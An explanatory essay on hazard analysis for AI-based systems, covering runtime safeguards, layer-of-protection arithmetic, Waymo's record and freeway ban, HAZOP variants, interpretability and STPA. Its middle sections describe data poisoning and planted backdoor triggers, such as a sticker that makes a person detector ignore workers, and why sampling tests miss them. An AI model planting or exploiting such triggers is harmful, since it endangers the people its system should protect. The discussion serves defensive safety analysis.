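Suppose a factory vehicle travels at 2 metres per second and brakes at 1 metre per second squared, so it needs 2 metres to stop. If the switch checks ten times a second and the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond, the vehicle may travel another 0.6 metres before it starts braking. The simple controller therefore has to take over while the nearest obstacle is at least 2.6 metres away. If the obstacle is a person walking towards the vehicle at 1.5 metres per second, the distance rises to about 6 metres.

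Engineers can prove such a rule correct without knowing anything about the model, so Simplex is the safeguard that best fits the black-box argument. Its weak point is the distance measurement. If that comes from the same learned detector that missed the person, the switch will treat the path as clear and leave the model in control. Simplex therefore protects well against bad decisions made from accurate information, but it needs another source of information to protect against a missed person. Dario and colleagues point out that computer vision has no straightforward alternative to deep learning.

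### A different sensor

On a factory floor, a safety laser scanner can also catch the model's errors. It measures the distance to whatever is in front of it and stops the vehicle if anything enters a set zone. It doesn't have to distinguish a person from a pallet, so it needs no learned component. Chambers describes it as a traditional deterministic system and assumes it fails one time in 100.

This works because the vehicle is slow and the zone is short. A car travelling at 30 metres per second and braking at 7 metres per second squared needs 64 metres to stop, even if braking starts instantly. A zone that long would nearly always contain other cars, signs or barriers. The safeguard would therefore have to distinguish the objects that matter from those that don't, and designers usually need another learned component for that.

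A second sensor is still useful when the first has physical limits. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the driverless-taxi company Waymo calls a mix of sensor types indispensable and says that cameras alone are not enough. Lidar supplies its own light, so it works in the dark. But a system that passes every sensor's readings to one model is still exposed to that model's mistakes. A separate lidar detector has its own blind spots, as the missed road users in the test by Yatbaz and colleagues show. It may also share some of the camera model's blind spots if both models learned from the same labels.

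### People and fences

HSE guidance treats an operator who has to take action as part of the safety-related system, so engineers have to assess the operator's reliability along with the equipment's. Under HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, alarms that count towards safety are "highly managed alarms" and need more administration and documentation than ordinary ones.

According to Chambers's 2016 talk, HSE doesn't count an operator as a separate layer if the operator relies on the sensor and display of the ordinary control system, acts through a device that belongs to another layer, or has other demands on their time. For example, before the 2005 fire at the Buncefield fuel depot, operators both filled the tanks and guarded against overfilling. Fuel storage sites later added a final electromechanical layer that didn't depend on the operators.

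Similar problems arise when a person supervises a model. A remote operator who watches the model's own display may be unable to see a person the model has missed. If the operator takes five seconds to react, a vehicle moving at 2 metres per second will have travelled 10 metres. People also stop responding to alarms that are frequently false. A supervisor with little to do may stop watching, as the Uber operator in Tempe did.

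A fence makes no predictions, raises no false alarms and works the same way whatever the model does. But engineers can use one only where they can keep people and the machine apart, and many learned components are attractive because they let people and machines share a space.

### Do the safeguards fail together?

Engineers need to know how much protection several safeguards give in total. In the chemical industry, a HAZOP team often refers its worst scenarios for layer of protection analysis (LOPA). The analyst takes one cause and one consequence, estimates how often the cause will occur, and multiplies this by each layer's chance of failing when needed. The result is an estimate of how often the harm will occur, which the analyst compares with a target.

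Chambers applies LOPA to the driverless factory vehicle in the 2025 presentation. The vehicle carries materials between machines, and a model makes all its steering and speed decisions from cameras and lidar. In the first scenario, the surroundings gradually change until the model makes a navigation error that could cause a collision. Chambers assumes 0.1 such errors a year, or one every ten years, and lists four layers:

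| Layer | Chance of failure | Chambers's note on independence |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle's own anomaly detector | 0.1 | May fail together with the model if both learned from similar data |
| Remote override by an operator | 0.1 | Depends on fatigue and reaction time |
| Second collision-avoidance system, using lidar | 0.01 | A different sensor and algorithm make a shared failure less likely |
| Hard-wired emergency stop, which an operator presses | 0.1 | Independent of the AI software |

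Multiplying the five numbers gives 1 in a million a year. The target is 1 in 100,000, so the vehicle appears to be ten times safer than required.

The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently of the model and of one another. Chambers's own notes cast doubt on this, and the presentation concludes that analysts can't assume independence, because AI failures can spread across software boundaries. But the worksheet doesn't change the numbers to reflect these doubts. The table below does so. Its first row is Chambers's result, and the others are our calculation, in which each row adds one more assumption to the row above:

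| Assumption | Calculation | Collisions per year | Compared with the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four layers are independent | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 | 1 in a million | Ten times better |
| The anomaly detector shares the model's fault | 0.1 × 1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 | Equal, with no margin |
| The two layers that need the operator count as one | 0.1 × 1 × 0.1 × 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 | Ten times worse |
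| The second lidar system fails one time in ten | 0.1 × 1 × 0.1 × 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 | A hundred times worse |

The anomaly detector may well share a fault with the model, since the scenario begins with a change in the surroundings that may be missing from the training data of both. The assumption about the operator follows from the rules in Chambers's earlier talk. The remote override and the emergency stop both need somebody to notice the danger and react. If the same tired person is responsible for both, the second gives little extra protection.

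The worksheet gives the second lidar system a risk reduction factor of 100, which also looks generous. Chambers counts lidar as a different type of sensor, but the vehicle's main model already uses lidar. Chambers also classes the second system as AI, and according to the 2016 talk, the process industry's safety standard allows an ordinary control system a factor of less than ten.

Measurements of real monitors suggest that the anomaly detector's failure chance of 0.1, which means it catches 90 per cent of errors, may be optimistic even without a shared fault. FAME did slightly better in its test, but the three runway monitors together caught only 48 per cent, and the lidar monitor reached 90 per cent only by raising false alarms on 64 per cent of good frames. This matters less than the question about the operator, because with a detector that catches 48 per cent of errors, the figure in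 the first row would rise to about 5 in a million, which still meets the target.

Chambers's second scenario, in which a person unexpectedly enters the vehicle's path, has stronger layers: the anomaly detector (0.1), a safety laser scanner (0.01), the second lidar system (0.01) and fencing (0.1). Starting from 0.1 events a year, the result is 1 in 10 million against a target of 1 in a million. But lidar and laser scanners both detect reflected laser light, so dust or a very dark surface might affect both. If they count as one layer, the result rises to 1 in 100,000, ten times worse than the target. The fence is also doubtful, because a person in the vehicle's path may already have got past it.

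If a fraction c of the model's errors occur in conditions that also make every layer fail, the vehicle will have at least 0.1 × c collisions a year, however many layers its designers add. To meet the first scenario's target of 1 in 100,000, c must be no more than 1 in 10,000.

Engineers would ideally measure how often a safeguard fails by testing it on inputs that the model gets wrong. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it fails in at most 1 in 100 of those cases, they need to test it on about 300 model errors without a failure. If the model errs once in 10,000 inputs, finding 300 errors takes about three million inputs. Engineers can save time by inserting artificial errors into the model's output, but those tests leave out conditions such as glare, dust or an unusual posture, which might cause a real error and also disable the safeguard.

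The starting figure of 0.1 errors a year also needs evidence. If the vehicle meets 25,000 people and obstacles a year, that figure means one error in 250,000 encounters, and supporting it would take about 750,000 failure-free tests. Errors caused by a change in the surroundings also tend to recur. If the factory lays a reflective floor that causes the model to make an error, the vehicle may repeat it on every trip until somebody notices. With fifty such errors in a year, the expected number of collisions would rise to 5 in 100,000 a year, five times the target, even with Chambers's four independent layers.

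### Waymo's record in 2026

Waymo's taxis combine learned components with several types of sensor, and have driven on public roads long enough to show what the whole system can achieve. Waymo calculates that, over 271 million driverless miles, its cars were in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been, with larger differences for pedestrians and cyclists (Loupia, 2026, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*). Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) gives the reduction as 82%. Together, the two figures imply about 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers.

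An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety supports the same conclusion. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* reports that the study found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles. This is strong evidence that engineers can build a safe system around components that make mistakes, but it doesn't show how often the models were wrong or which safeguards prevented harm.

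On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The same week, another Waymo car appeared to try to get around a traffic break, in which highway patrol cars hold back traffic. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that similar incidents had occurred on 18 May, followed by restrictions and corrective actions. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways.

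Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, notes that this was the second time in 2026 that safety problems had led the company to halt freeway rides in California.

The crash record and the ban are compatible because construction closures make up only a small part of the 271 million miles. Also, if a car enters a closure and hits nobody, the event isn't counted as an injury crash, even if workers were close by.

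Three cars entering one closure also suggests a common cause. Cars in a fleet run much the same software and may all make the same mistake in the same place, whereas human drivers make many of their mistakes separately. It isn't clear from the news reports whether the fault lay in perception, mapping or planning. But extra sensors might not have helped, because every sensor could have detected the cones correctly while the software misinterpreted them. A safeguard that only checked for obstacles within stopping distance could also have found the lane clear.

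A HAZOP team could have identified this hazard without looking inside any model. Molloy and McDermid's camera study includes the drivable area as a parameter, and applying the guide word "more" to it would cover a system that treats a closed lane as open. Finding a safeguard that works during the drive is difficult. An operating-domain detector can detect from a car's position that it is on a freeway, but not that workers closed a lane an hour ago, unless somebody has reported the closure.

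Waymo and the regulator therefore removed all freeways from the operating domain, which is a much blunter limit. California's restriction will stay until Waymo shows that its corrections work. Showing that a car enters fewer than 1 in 1,000 closures would take about 3,000 varied, independent closures without a mistake. The order covers testing as well as passenger service, so Waymo will have to test most of these closures in simulation, on private tracks or in other states.

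## What is missed by not looking inside the model?

A HAZOP table has a column for causes, and a team that treats the model as a black box has little to write there. The tables that Molloy and McDermid filled in for a lane-centring camera and a cruise-control radar contain 46 deviations. All 46 rows list "incorrect interpretation" of the sensor's data and an out-of-range data value as possible causes, and 42 list a malfunctioning camera or radar unit. The tables contain only seven different causes in total.

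The few differences between the causes listed in each row make sense. For example, the broken camera is missing from the row about extra lane markings, presumably because a broken camera wouldn't produce extra lines. But the one entry that could refer to learning is the same in every row, so a car that mistakes a cycle lane for part of the road has the same listed cause as one that misjudges a bend.

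"Circulation pump fails" was an adequate cause in the refinery worksheet because a maintenance engineer knows how pumps fail and can inspect this one. "Incorrect interpretation" mostly restates the deviation, so an engineer learns from it that the model was wrong, but not what to inspect.

Molloy and McDermid write much more about causes in their text than they record in their tables. They distinguish objects that the system never detects from objects that it detects but discards because it can't classify them. They also discuss optical illusions such as the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. Some image-recognition networks make much the same error as people, and Molloy and McDermid report that illusions of this type have appeared in several safety-critical cases.

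They suggest training the model on more scenes without straight lines and right angles, or adding a sensor such as lidar that measures distance directly. A team that knew only that the distances were sometimes wrong could choose the lidar, but it would be unlikely to think of changing the training scenes without a theory of why the model errs.

### Different faults behind the same row

Suppose a worksheet for a factory vehicle contains the deviation "no person reported". At least six faults in the model's development could produce it. The examples here are invented:

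| Fault | Example | When ordinary tests miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | Labellers marked crouching workers as equipment | The same labellers marked the test images |
| Missing data | Nobody photographed the night shift | The test images also come from the day shift |
| Spurious cue | The model detects high-visibility vests, not people | Everyone in the test images wears a vest |
| Poisoned data | An attacker altered some training images to teach the model a mistake | The tests leave out the situation the attacker chose |
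| Planted trigger | The model ignores anyone standing next to a certain sticker | No test image contains the sticker |
| Weak performance on one group | The model often misses people in dark overalls | Testers report only the average |

The remedies have little in common. Relabelling doesn't help if the training data leaves out the night shift, and more photographs of workers in vests would reinforce the spurious cue. A team that knows only that the model sometimes misses people can't tell the developers what to fix. It can still add a laser scanner, which would help in all six cases if the vehicle is slow enough.

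Good testing can expose most of these faults if somebody suspects them. The planted trigger, or backdoor, is an exception. An attacker can create one by poisoning the training data so that the model behaves normally until a chosen signal appears.

If the sticker appears by chance in one ordinary image in 100 million, it adds almost nothing to the error rate used in the fault tree. 30,000 random tests would have about a 0.03 per cent chance of including it, so the model would pass. The attacker could then put the sticker up in the factory, and the vehicle would fail to detect anyone standing beside the sticker. Sampling ordinary use cannot give the probability of this attack, because that depends on what the attacker decides to do.

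An independent safeguard such as a laser scanner would still stop the vehicle, because it was not trained on the poisoned images. Where no such scanner is possible, as with a fast car, there is no good protection against a planted trigger unless somebody checks the model or where its data came from.

### HILLS: a HAZOP on three levels

The main proposal for finding such faults within a HAZOP is the modified method of Qi and colleagues, which they call HILLS (Hierarchical HAZOP-Like method for Learning-Enabled Systems). They argue that a study of the whole system alone can't find deviations in the way a model was developed, so they add two more levels:

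- **System level:** The team studies the hardware, the software and the data passing between them, much as in an ordinary HAZOP.
- **Development lifecycle:** The nodes are steps in making and installing the model, such as collecting data, labelling it, choosing the training settings and deploying the result.
- **Inside the model:** The nodes are parts of the network. In a model of up to five layers, each layer is a node. In a larger one, the team groups the layers into blocks by function.

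Qi and colleagues call a problem on the lower two levels a "latent hazard", because a wrong label can't hurt anyone until it affects what the hardware does. They list attacks separately, as threats.

The guidewords also change. At the lifecycle level, "less" means too little data and "part of" means an incomplete definition or setting. "More" means a large amount of data, which is seldom a problem in itself. The new guidewords are "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete", "perturbed" (an outsider has tampered with the data) and "incapable" (some of the data can't be labelled).

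Their example is an underwater robot that uses a camera and a learned detector to find its dock. Six of the published rows read, in substance:

| Level and node | Deviation | Hazard, latent hazard or threat | Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System: camera to classifier | No action | Erratic path | Sensor briefly sends no data | Acoustic guidance |
| Lifecycle: labelling | Wrong label | Low accuracy | Labeller's mistake | Check the labels against the true answers |
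| Lifecycle: data collection | Attacked | Poisoned data | Contaminated input data | Check where the data came from |
| Lifecycle: deployment | Attacked | Backdoor | Disturbance inserted into the input | Use explanation tools on the input |
| Inside: feature extraction | Imprecise extraction | Wrong outputs | Too few layers | Use more layers |
| Inside: feature extraction | Wrong extraction | Loss of image information | Unsuitable setting in a pooling layer, which shrinks the image | Choose a suitable type of pooling |

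The lifecycle rows improve on "incorrect interpretation" because each lists something that a particular person can check. They also rightly give different remedies for mislabelled and poisoned data. A team that looked only at the interface might never have asked where the training images came from.

Some lifecycle rows are still weak. The backdoor row describes how an attacker sets off the trigger but not how the trigger got into the model, so a reader might guard the camera and overlook the training data. The table's second remedy for labelling mistakes is to keep the classifier's reliability on critical objects above some value X. This is a limit on the model's outputs, and a black-box study of a similar robot produced the same limit.

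The rows from inside the model add much less. The paper prints six, all for the feature-extraction block, and none mentions the dock, the water or anything else about the robot. The same rows could be written for an unrelated image classifier. Most of the remedies just reverse the cause, such as adding layers where there were too few. One row concerns the learning rate, a training setting that controls how much the model changes at each step, so it belongs on the lifecycle level.

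These rows are vague because nobody has stated what a given layer is supposed to extract, so the team has no baseline for calling an extraction "imprecise". The team can only check whether the final output is wrong, and it can do that at the interface.

Qi and colleagues let a team stop before studying the inside of the model if it has found and dealt with all the hazards at the higher levels, where they assume remedies are easier to apply. This saves work, but the stopping rule is hard to apply. By their own argument, a team can't see the latent hazards of one level from the level above, so it can't know that it has found everything until it has examined the level below.

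The HILLS paper demonstrates the method on its own example and doesn't compare it with an ordinary HAZOP. Its claim that HILLS complements HAZOP is plausible for the lifecycle level, but nobody has measured the gain. A fair trial would have one team use HILLS and another use ordinary HAZOP on the same system, with the same deliberately introduced faults, such as a batch of wrong labels and a planted trigger. It would then compare how many faults each team found and how many hours it took.

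### Linking a bad label to a collision

A list of latent hazards is useful for safety only if the team can tell which ones could hurt someone. Qi and colleagues first try to connect the system and lifecycle levels by matching guidewords. "No action" at system level and "no localisation" at lifecycle level both contain "no", so the team should ask whether one causes the other, though the shared word isn't evidence that it does. Qi and colleagues admit that the choice of guidewords is quite subjective and that the method works only when people happen to choose the same word at both levels.

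They then propose a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows join related events and each event has a table of probabilities that depend on the events leading to it. Invented figures show what such a network could do. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a batch of training labels is bad. With bad labels, the detector has a 50 per cent chance of missing its reliability target, and with good labels a 5 per cent chance. The overall chance of missing the target is:

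0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.095

If the detector misses its target, the chance that bad labels were involved is 0.05 / 0.095, or about 53 per cent, so the labels are a good place to start. A label check that halved the chance of a bad batch would reduce the overall chance of missing the target from 9.5 to about 7 per cent. A team could compare that reduction with the cost of the check.

The published network doesn't supply the frequency of misclassification that a fault tree needs. It is a fragment with probabilities chosen for illustration, and its arrows run from a threat to its possible causes and then to remedies. Qi and colleagues suggest setting the probability of some threats to 100 per cent, which may help engineers who already assume an attack decide which cause to examine. They call the practical use of such networks an open challenge.

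Developers could measure some of the missing numbers. To estimate the effect of bad labels, they could train the detector 20 times on clean labels and 20 times on labels with deliberate mistakes, and count how often each version missed its target. They would have to repeat this for every kind of fault and perhaps for every new design. Expert judgement takes less work, but experts have little experience of how a given labelling error changes a given network.

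### A "black box" with rows for its training data

The driverless factory vehicle in the presentation by Chambers shows how difficult it is to keep causes out of a HAZOP. One slide describes the vehicle's AI as a "black-box". The HAZOP worksheet on the next slide contains five rows:

| Parameter | Guideword | Deviation | Causes include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor input | Misinterpretation | Takes a reflective floor for open space | Glare; sensor drifting out of calibration |
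| Training data quality | Bias amplification | Detects some objects, such as dark ones, less well | Too little variety in the training data |
| Model confidence | Overconfidence | Tries risky manoeuvres | Nobody properly validated the confidence scores |
| Algorithm state | Drift | Gets worse over time and moves erratically | Changes in the surroundings; ageing equipment |
| Feature importance | Generalisation failure | Responds badly to an unfamiliar arrangement of obstacles | Training on too few unusual scenes |

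The sensor input is clearly at the interface, as is the confidence score if the model reports one, but training data quality and feature importance (how much the model relies on each aspect of its input) are not. Chambers uses "black box" to mean that engineers can't follow the model's reasoning, but still expects them to ask how developers trained it.

The row about dark objects shows the benefit. An analysis at the interface would group this fault with every other missed object, under "no object reported". A team that considers the variety of the training data has a reason to ask which objects are rare in it, and may then test dark ones separately. The developers can also act on the recommendation to add unusual cases to the training data.

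But the new guidewords work somewhat differently from the old ones. "More" can apply to flow, pressure, distance or speed, and it helps the team find combinations that nobody had considered. "Bias amplification" hardly makes sense with any parameter except training data, and each of the five rows has its own guideword. The new guidewords work as a checklist of known machine learning faults, which is useful but won't help a team find faults that aren't on it.

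Chambers also scores the vehicle's failures for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiplies the three scores. Contaminated training data gets 8 × 3 × 9 = 216, the second highest total of the four failures listed, and its 9 is the highest of the four scores for difficulty of detection. In the fault tree, the basic event "insufficient or biased training data" appears in two places. An analyst who wrote "model wrong" in both would not have recorded that the two failures can share a cause.

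The presentation concludes that most of the AI-related hazards came from the data pipeline and the algorithms. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the assessment set hardware faults aside and used guidewords about data and algorithms, so it was likely to find hazards of that kind. The worksheets are also conceptual examples, not records of faults in a working vehicle.

### Can somebody else look for the causes?

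Defenders of the black-box approach can reply that the HAZOP team doesn't have to find these faults, as long as somebody does. The team decides what the model must achieve, and data scientists decide how to achieve it and collect evidence that they have. Molloy and McDermid intend this division. Their study produces safety requirements for the learned component, which are then used, along with its context of use, as the starting point for a separate process called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems). Molloy and McDermid developed their method because they knew of no other analysis that would supply those requirements for perception.

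*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), a position paper on hazard analysis for a wide range of applications with learned components, criticises existing approaches for concentrating on the model. It recommends that analysts anticipate harms early in development, then design controls against them in the model, the rest of the system or both. On this view, a system-level study helps data scientists by identifying which of the model's many possible faults matter.

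The reply holds for ordinary data faults. A HAZOP team is poorly equipped to check a million labels, and data scientists have tools for it. In the road-sign example from the automotive standard, developers examining their dataset noticed that it contained too little heavy rain.

However, the division works only if the requirement contains what the data scientists need. Suppose the HAZOP team asks for a detector that misses at most one worker in 10,000, and the detector passes the data scientists' test on a representative sample. Both groups have done their jobs, but neither can see the hazard if the night shift wears dark overalls and few people in the images do. The data scientists may have noticed how few dark overalls there are without knowing that the night shift wears them, and the HAZOP team knows what the night shift wears but has never seen the images.

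Molloy and McDermid discuss a few derived requirements in the text, but their published tables leave out the column that lists them, so readers can't check how much information the data scientists would receive. The requirement for relative velocity is that the value be correct to within some error, which doesn't indicate where to look for a fault.

A planted trigger causes a worse problem, because a model that contains one can meet every requirement on its ordinary outputs. The data scientists would need a different kind of requirement, such as being able to trace each training image to a trusted source. A team that applies "no", "more" and "late" to the model's outputs has no particular reason to write such a requirement. The HILLS guideword for tampering, "perturbed", would prompt the team to consider one.

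Both gaps can be closed without a full three-level HAZOP. A person who knows the training data could join the HAZOP team, just as the instrument engineer does in a chemical plant. When the others described the night shift, that person could mention that it was missing from the training data. The team could also study each model's development once. The causes in the 46 rows hardly vary, so the team need not go through the training data for every row. It would then mark which rows each data fault could affect, and return to those rows when the developers retrain the model.

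This arrangement keeps most of the black-box method. The team still finds the hazards at the interface and doesn't need to know what each layer does. Unlike in the strong version of the argument, though, someone does look for causes.

### What interpretability could add

Interpretability research, which tries to work out what the parts of a trained network do, advanced quickly in 2026. If engineers understood those parts, they might make the HAZOP rows for the model's internals much more specific than "use more layers".

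Cammarata gives the most optimistic account in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, and calls it a working hypothesis. Researchers had long thought that single neurons, the basic units of a network, often mix unrelated concepts. Cammarata estimates that in one language model about 90 per cent of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) have one main job, and that only 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. In an improved version of an old image-recognition network, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original.

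Other work supports part of this. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) wrote short descriptions of a language model's neurons. A second model used these descriptions to predict, with 95 per cent accuracy, whether a neuron would respond to a passage. The comparison passages were random text, which is easier to tell apart than closely related passages. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of the cases they sampled.

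For the factory vehicle, an engineer with such tools might find that the "person" output depends on a neuron that responds to high-visibility vests. The engineer could then replace "incorrect interpretation" with this specific cause, and the developers could remove it before the vehicle encountered anyone without a vest. This use is still hypothetical, since most of the new results concern language models and none of these researchers tried the tools in a HAZOP.

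The tools may also help find planted triggers. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap compared a model's neurons before and after retraining, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues translated a language model's internal states into text. AI agents with these translations were better at investigating a deliberately misaligned model than agents without them, and could succeed without the model's training data. This would be useful to a manufacturer that buys a model and never sees the data it was trained on.

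Removing a trigger is harder. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 small models by adjusting their internal signals. Without knowledge of the trigger, their method did no better than random adjustments. It worked better when they built the adjustment from the trigger, which a real user wouldn't know.

Understanding single neurons also isn't the same as understanding the network. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) studies connections that look as if they have a function but are useless or even harmful to the model's behaviour. They make a network hard to read even when its parts are clear. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Cammarata, measured 23 open models and found that larger ones use more neurons for each piece of text, though a smaller share of their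 total. The largest model in one family needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

A description of a neuron also covers only what the neuron does, so a HAZOP team would still have to supply the design intent, meaning what the neuron ought to do. People can often do this from a description. Most engineers would agree, for example, that a person detector shouldn't depend on vests. They can't do it for the parts that nobody has described. If 2 to 4 per cent of the poles in a network with a million neurons were undescribed, that would be 40,000 to 80,000 poles, and a planted trigger might need only a few of them.

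## Can harm occur when no component deviates from its intent?

Most of the hazards in the worksheets so far begin with something going wrong, such as a stopped pump or a missed pedestrian. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (April 2026), Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues that in a growing number of accidents every part works as its designers intended, and the harm comes from how the parts interact or from a wrong or missing requirement. A team that searches for departures from the intent may then find nothing. Leveson recommends using STPA instead, a method she helped create.

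### An explosion without a failed part

Leveson's main example is the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Operators were restarting a reactor after its catalyst pellets were replaced, and they warmed it with liquid ethylbenzene. Everyone believed that ethylbenzene couldn't react with the catalyst, but it did, and the reaction produced gas. Liquid in a connected vessel then rose above its limit. An automatic system closed the outlet to the flare, which burns off waste gas, to keep the liquid out. This also trapped the gas, and the pressure rose too fast for the relief valves. According to Leveson, the automatic system and the relief valves all worked as designed until the reactor burst.

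The belief about the catalyst had once been correct. Scientists had shown that the original pellets didn't react with ethylbenzene, but their composition changed over the years and nobody repeated the tests. A hospital that tested one version of a model and now runs another is in a similar position.

Leveson argues that in most accidents involving software, the software does what its developers wanted, but they misunderstood the plant or overlooked one of its possible states.

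This criticism applies less to HAZOP than to methods that look only for broken parts, and Leveson accepts that HAZOP covers deviations as well as failures. At Moerdijk, the temperature, the pressure and the liquid level all left their intended ranges, and "high level" is an ordinary HAZOP deviation. The refinery team also found that a temperature controller could overheat the furnace while working perfectly. The criticism therefore applies mainly where the intent is wrong or where the team misjudges the consequences of a deviation. Even then, another method may not help, since an STPA team at Moerdijk that shared the general belief about the catalyst could also have missed the reaction.

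### STPA in four steps: a hospital alarm

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, applied STPA to three AI systems. One is an alarm under development in the Netherlands for premature babies. A model estimates each baby's risk of late-onset sepsis, a dangerous infection, before doctors suspect it. The alarm prompts a doctor to consider testing, and the doctor makes the final decision. For this system, the four steps work roughly as follows:

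1. **Define the losses and hazards.** The losses include a baby's death or injury, wasted time, damage to the doctor's reputation and a breach of privacy. A hazard is a state of the system that could lead to a loss, such as a wrong diagnosis.
2. **Draw the control structure.** This is a diagram of who or what controls what. The doctor is a controller, who acts on the baby by ordering tests and treatment. Examinations, test results and the alarm provide feedback. Each controller also has a "process model", a picture of the current state of whatever it controls, which may be wrong.
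3. **Identify unsafe control actions.** The team asks when each action could cause a hazard.
4. **Identify loss scenarios.** The team asks why a controller might act unsafely, for example because feedback is missing, and writes requirements to prevent it.

The third step uses a short list of prompts. Applied to the action "treat the baby for sepsis", they might produce:

| Prompt | Unsafe control action |
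|---|---|
| Not taken | The doctor doesn't treat a baby who has sepsis |
| Taken | The doctor gives antibiotics to a baby who doesn't need them |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The doctor starts treatment after the infection has spread |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The doctor stops treatment while the infection persists |

These prompts closely resemble HAZOP's "no", "as well as", "late" and "less", but the team applies them to somebody's decision rather than to the model's output.

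In the fourth step, the team might ask why a doctor would leave a sick baby untreated. One answer is that the alarm stayed silent and the doctor, who had come to rely on it, took silence to mean the baby was well. Rismani and colleagues list users' wrong mental models as one of the main kinds of loss scenario. In their example, a doctor doesn't understand the reason for an alarm and orders the wrong laboratory test.

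Invented figures show how much doctors' reliance on an alarm can matter. Suppose 100 babies develop sepsis and doctors without the alarm would detect 80 of them early. The new alarm detects 75, which meets its requirement. If the doctors keep checking as before, and their misses are independent of the alarm's, only about 5 babies are not detected early (100 × 0.2 × 0.25). If the doctors stop checking and wait for the alarm, 25 are not detected early, 5 more than before the hospital installed it, even though the alarm still meets its requirement.

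A HAZOP team working at the interface would have a row for "no alarm" and would probably list the doctors' routine checks as a safeguard. That entry would be accurate on the day of the study but might become less so over the following months, because staff have less reason to check babies when the alarm is usually right. A layer of protection analysis that still gave the checks full credit would then overstate the protection, even if it used the correct error rate for the model.

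To draw the control diagram, the team must also decide whether the doctor or the model is in charge. If the doctor may ignore the alarm, the alarm is feedback. If the hospital requires doctors to follow it, the model controls the doctor, as Rismani and colleagues point out. The software and its possible wrong outputs are the same in both cases, but a false alarm is more likely to lead to unnecessary treatment when doctors must follow it.

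### Two comparisons with HAZOP

For evidence, Leveson relies most on a 2022 study by Jamal and colleagues of a fertilizer plant. An experienced team had carried out a HAZOP on the plant's carbon dioxide removal system before start-up, and independent reviewers had looked for gaps in the results. The HAZOP produced 436 actions. A hydrogen fire later occurred during operation. A separate team of qualified analysts, who did not know about the fire, then applied STPA to the same system using only information from before start-up.

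The HAZOP team had missed a requirement to cut off the seal gas supply when the methanator, one of the plant's reactors, shut down automatically. That omission contributed to the fire. If the design never called for the valve to close, a valve that stayed open matched the design intent, so applying the guidewords would not have revealed a deviation. Leveson reports that only the STPA team anticipated the causes and the corrective actions. It had less than half as many people as the HAZOP team, took less than half the time and knew the plant less well.

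Both teams found ordinary physical problems such as blocked valves. The researchers concluded that the HAZOP had not adequately considered several other kinds of problem. The table groups them, with an invented equivalent for the sepsis alarm:

| What the HAZOP overlooked | Possible equivalent on the ward |
|---|---|
| Weak design or unsafe logic in the automation | The software treats a disconnected sensor as a normal reading |
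| Missing safety functions | Nothing warns the staff if the alarm software stops running |
| Missing feedback | The doctor can't see that the latest score uses yesterday's measurements |
| Controllers that interact or give conflicting commands | The alarm calls for a drug that a separate prescribing system blocks |
| Operators' wrong assumptions about the automation | Nurses take silence to mean that a baby is well |
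| Automation that behaves inconsistently | The alarm covers every baby except those below a certain weight |
| Gaps in procedures and training, and untested assumptions about people | Nobody has checked whether a doctor is free to respond at night |
| Common causes that defeat redundancy | The alarm and the bedside monitor use the same sensor |

Most of these problems could arise around a learned component, however accurate it is. But the comparison is limited evidence for Leveson's claim because it covers only one plant, which had no learned component. Leveson's reference also appears to list John Thomas, who wrote the STPA handbook with Leveson, as an author of the study.

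The choice of plant is a larger problem. The HAZOP had already missed the cause of a fire when the STPA team began, so on that hazard STPA could only match or beat HAZOP. A fairer trial would include plants where a HAZOP had found a serious flaw, to see whether an STPA team would find it too. Leveson also doesn't report how many of the 436 HAZOP actions the STPA team would have recommended.

A second comparison shows more clearly how a HAZOP team can miss an interaction. *A Systems Approach to Safety using STAMP/STPA* (Thomas, 2020) describes an industrial cooling system whose controller shut the process down if the coolant's flow or pressure fell too low or its temperature rose too high. One faulty sensor could trigger a needless shutdown, which cost about $1 million, so engineers installed three sensors of each type. They programmed the new controller to assume that any sensor with a reading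 outside its range was broken and ignore it, and to shut the process down if all three sensors of one type seemed broken.

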